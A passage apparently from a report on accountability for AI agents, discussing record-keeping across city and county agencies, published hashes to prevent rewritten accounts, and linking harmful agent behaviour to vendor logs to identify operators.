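These are large improvements, but the researchers could collect evidence from every agent, whereas the city and the county would first have to agree on what to record and when to share it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the orchestrating agent responsible for keeping the records consistent across organizations. In the van example, the county would have that role, so the city would depend on the county's account of its own search. Publishing hashes at the time would at least stop the county from rewriting that account after a complaint.

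On the open internet, the two sides may have no agreement. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that someone harmed by an agent can see what it did but can't connect that behaviour to the model vendor's logs, which could identify the operator. The paper proposes a way to connect them when the agent's model runs on a vendor's servers. This would not help if the model runs on the operator's own computer, because there would be no vendor log.
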